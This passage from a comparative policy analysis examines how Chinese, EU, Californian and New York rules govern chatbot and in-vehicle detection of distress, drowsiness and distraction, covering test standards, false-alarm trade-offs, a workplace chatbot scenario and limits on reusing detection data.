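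The final text still requires providers to promptly identify safety risks that users face. If a provider finds that a user's emotions are swinging to extremes, the chatbot must try to calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If a user shows clear signs that their life is in danger, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must conspicuously remind them that the replies come from AI. Providers must also give every user a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use.

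Providers probably have to look for problems, because they have a general duty to identify risks. A provider could argue that most of these duties begin only once it has "found" a problem, but that would be a weak defence. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. The Measures don't limit the signals a provider may use, and they cover services that work through text, images, sound and video. Of the laws compared here, the Measures come closest to requiring software to infer an emotion that the user hasn't stated.

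Some of the rules are meant to prevent manipulation. Providers may not foster emotional dependence by pandering to users, or make controlling users' psychology a design goal. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This would outlaw most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, whether or not the app reads emotions.

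Providers must assess their safety measures, including how they identify users in extreme states, before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial regulators review the reports every year and can inspect a company on site, but the Measures set no minimum accuracy. The highest fine under the Measures themselves is 200,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts at about $30,000, equal to two days of New York's maximum penalty. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which would worry a large company more than the fine.

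### Drowsy and distracted drivers

The EU's rules for vehicles are far more exact. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires vehicles to warn drivers who reach level 8 of the nine-level Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The system infers sleepiness from the driving, because a tired driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and drifts more within the lane.

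The manufacturer tests the system on at least ten people, who rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. For each person, it calculates the share of drowsy episodes that triggered a warning:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{warnings to drowsy drivers}}{\text{warnings to drowsy drivers} + \text{missed drowsy drivers}}$$

The system can pass if it catches more than 40% of episodes on average, or 35% on an open road, so it may miss more than half of them. The scoring is also generous, because a warning counts as correct if the driver's rating just before or after it was 7 or more, but a failure to warn normally counts as a miss only if the rating reached 8. If ten people had one episode each, a system with a true detection rate of only 30% would have about a 15% chance of passing the simulator test.

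Manufacturers must try to minimise errors, but the test sets no limit on false alarms. A system that beeped at every driver every few minutes would meet its numerical requirements. Annoyed drivers would then switch off the warnings, which the rules allow.

According to Europalov, distraction warnings have been compulsory in all new vehicles since 7 July 2026. They depend on where the driver is looking. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), the system must warn drivers who look down, for instance at a phone in their lap, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 49 metres in 3.5 seconds. The system doesn't have to warn a driver who gazes out of a side window. ETSC (2023), a European road-safety council, complained that the draft was too weak for the size of the problem.

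Authorities spot-check these systems with at least one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask, beard or moustache. Many drivers have at least one of these, so a pass is limited evidence that the system will work for them.

Both sets of rules forbid the system to rely on biometric data. For distraction warnings, this means only that the camera must not identify the driver. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, and its definition includes the driver's eye movements. A lorry driver's employer may therefore use the warnings because they concern attention and fatigue, not because the system avoids biometric data.

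### Despair at work

Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot for drafting letters. One evening an employee types, "I can't see the point of any of this any more." The next morning she speaks to it in a slow, flat voice.

| What the chatbot does | EU | California from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers an explicit suicidal message with a helpline | Outside the emotion ban | Probably allowed, probably not required |
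| Infers despair from bleak messages | Outside the emotion ban, but data-protection law applies | Appears forbidden, unless the safety clause allows it |
| Infers despair from her voice | Forbidden, unless a narrow exception applies | The same as for text |
| Detects from her voice that she is falling asleep | Outside the emotion ban | Probably outside the ban |

In the EU, the chatbot is allowed to treat her typed sentence as a sign of despair and reply with concern, because the sentence isn't biometric data. But an inference about her mental health is probably health data, which the GDPR specially protects, so the employer would need a strong legal ground to store or read it.

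California's SB 243 probably creates no duty here, because it excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as a business's operations or productivity. New York's law has a similar exclusion, according to EACCNY. If she had typed the same sentence to a companion app, the app's operator might have had to refer her to a crisis service. A general-purpose assistant that colleagues also use for company is harder to classify, because it is not used only for business.

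By contrast, California's AB 1883 bans inferring employees' emotions, and it seems to cover inferences from text. An employer whose chatbot detects distress in an employee's messages could argue that the chatbot only answers her and that nobody is monitoring her. That argument is weaker if the employer deliberately turned on distress detection, and it fails if her manager receives an alert.

Voice input is a harder case under EU law. A transcript of the speaker's words probably still counts as text, but many newer assistants process the sound directly, so even the developer may not know whether a reply depended on the words or the tone. The safety exception covers threats to life, and suicide is plainly one, but the Commission doesn't extend it to general monitoring of stress or well-being. A court could reasonably allow or prohibit a tool that listens to all staff to find the few who are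 suicidal.

According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the Commission considers detecting illness to be outside the ban. A vendor might therefore claim that its software detects depression, an illness, rather than despair, an emotion, even though it responds to the same flat voice in either case.

The employer's safest course under both laws is to have the chatbot respond only to explicit statements, show the helpline only to the employee and keep no record for managers. A chatbot set up this way would miss employees who only hint at what they feel.

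### Protection or surveillance

The case for mandatory detection is strongest where people can't or might not ask for help. Fatigue plays a part in 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU, according to the Commission, and drivers who are nodding off are bad at noticing it. If a system warned 40% of drowsy drivers and half of those stopped to rest, it could prevent at most 2% to 5% of crashes. The real figure would be lower, because some of the crashes had other causes too and the system is required to work only at higher speeds on well-marked roads. Even a 1% reduction would be a large benefit from a warning that doesn't reduce the driver's privacy outside the car.

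There is little evidence on outcomes. California's first reports are due in July 2027 and will give the number of referrals but not whether anyone got help. The Commission must also report on the vehicle rules by 7 July 2027. The parent regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to examine whether the safety systems work as intended, but requires error rates from real driving only for speed assistance.

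The main objection is that a system has to read everyone's messages to find the few people in danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may process and keep sensitive information about mental health, which could conflict with their privacy obligations. People may also get used to being monitored. The EU's distraction rules already let car manufacturers add warnings based on other inputs, including signs of "cognitive distraction". Once every car has a camera facing the driver, reading moods as well needs little more than new software.

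How serious the objection is depends on what happens after the system flags a user. Suppose a companion app has a million users, of whom 1,000 are in real danger in a given month. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Showing about 10,000 people a helpline number they don't need does little harm, but phoning their families would frighten many relatives and expose private conversations, sometimes to the person the user was upset about. China's Measures reduce this risk by requiring the call only when the danger is clear. Users might still stop confiding in a chatbot if they know it may contact their family. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports a related concern about the draft Measures from the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that having a person take over the conversation could backfire.

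Some academics want more inference. Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a Chinese social-science journal, criticise the Measures for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable and propose also considering people's mental state. The rules give special protection to minors and the elderly, so a lonely or depressed 40-year-old gets less protection. But under the proposal, a company would have to assess every adult's mental health to know whom to protect.

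### Keeping protective detection away from sales and discipline

An airline could also use a distress flag to sell a panicking customer an expensive ticket. The EU's vehicle rules have the strongest safeguard against such reuse. They require drowsiness and distraction systems to work in a closed loop, delete their data immediately after processing and never make it available to third parties. A haulage company therefore can't use the compulsory system's data to discipline a driver, and an insurer can't buy it. But the company can install its own camera, which these limits don't cover. Only data-protection law, employment law and the AI Act would then restrict how it uses the footage.

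China's limits are looser. Providers need the user's clear consent to pass conversations to third parties, unless another law allows it, and separate consent to train models on sensitive conversations. Users can delete their chat history. The Measures don't specifically stop a provider from using a distress flag for its own marketing, but they do ban manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm them. SB 243 keeps names out of the yearly report, but both it and New York's law leave the operator's internal use of the flags to general privacy law.

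A rule that lets companies use a distress flag only to protect the user is hard to enforce, because an outsider can't easily tell why a chatbot offered a discount at a particular moment. A rule that requires companies to delete the flag is easier to check, since a deleted flag can't be used for sales. But deletion makes accuracy harder to measure, because nobody can later examine the cases the system got wrong.

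The vehicle rules deal with this by requiring tests on volunteers before sale and keeping no data from ordinary drivers. Chatbot companies could also test their systems on conversations from volunteers, then delete individual flags in daily use and keep only totals. Lawmakers would have to require that test and set a pass mark, which neither state has done. Volunteers may write about suicide differently from people who think nobody is watching, so companies would still need a way for users to report cases the system missed.
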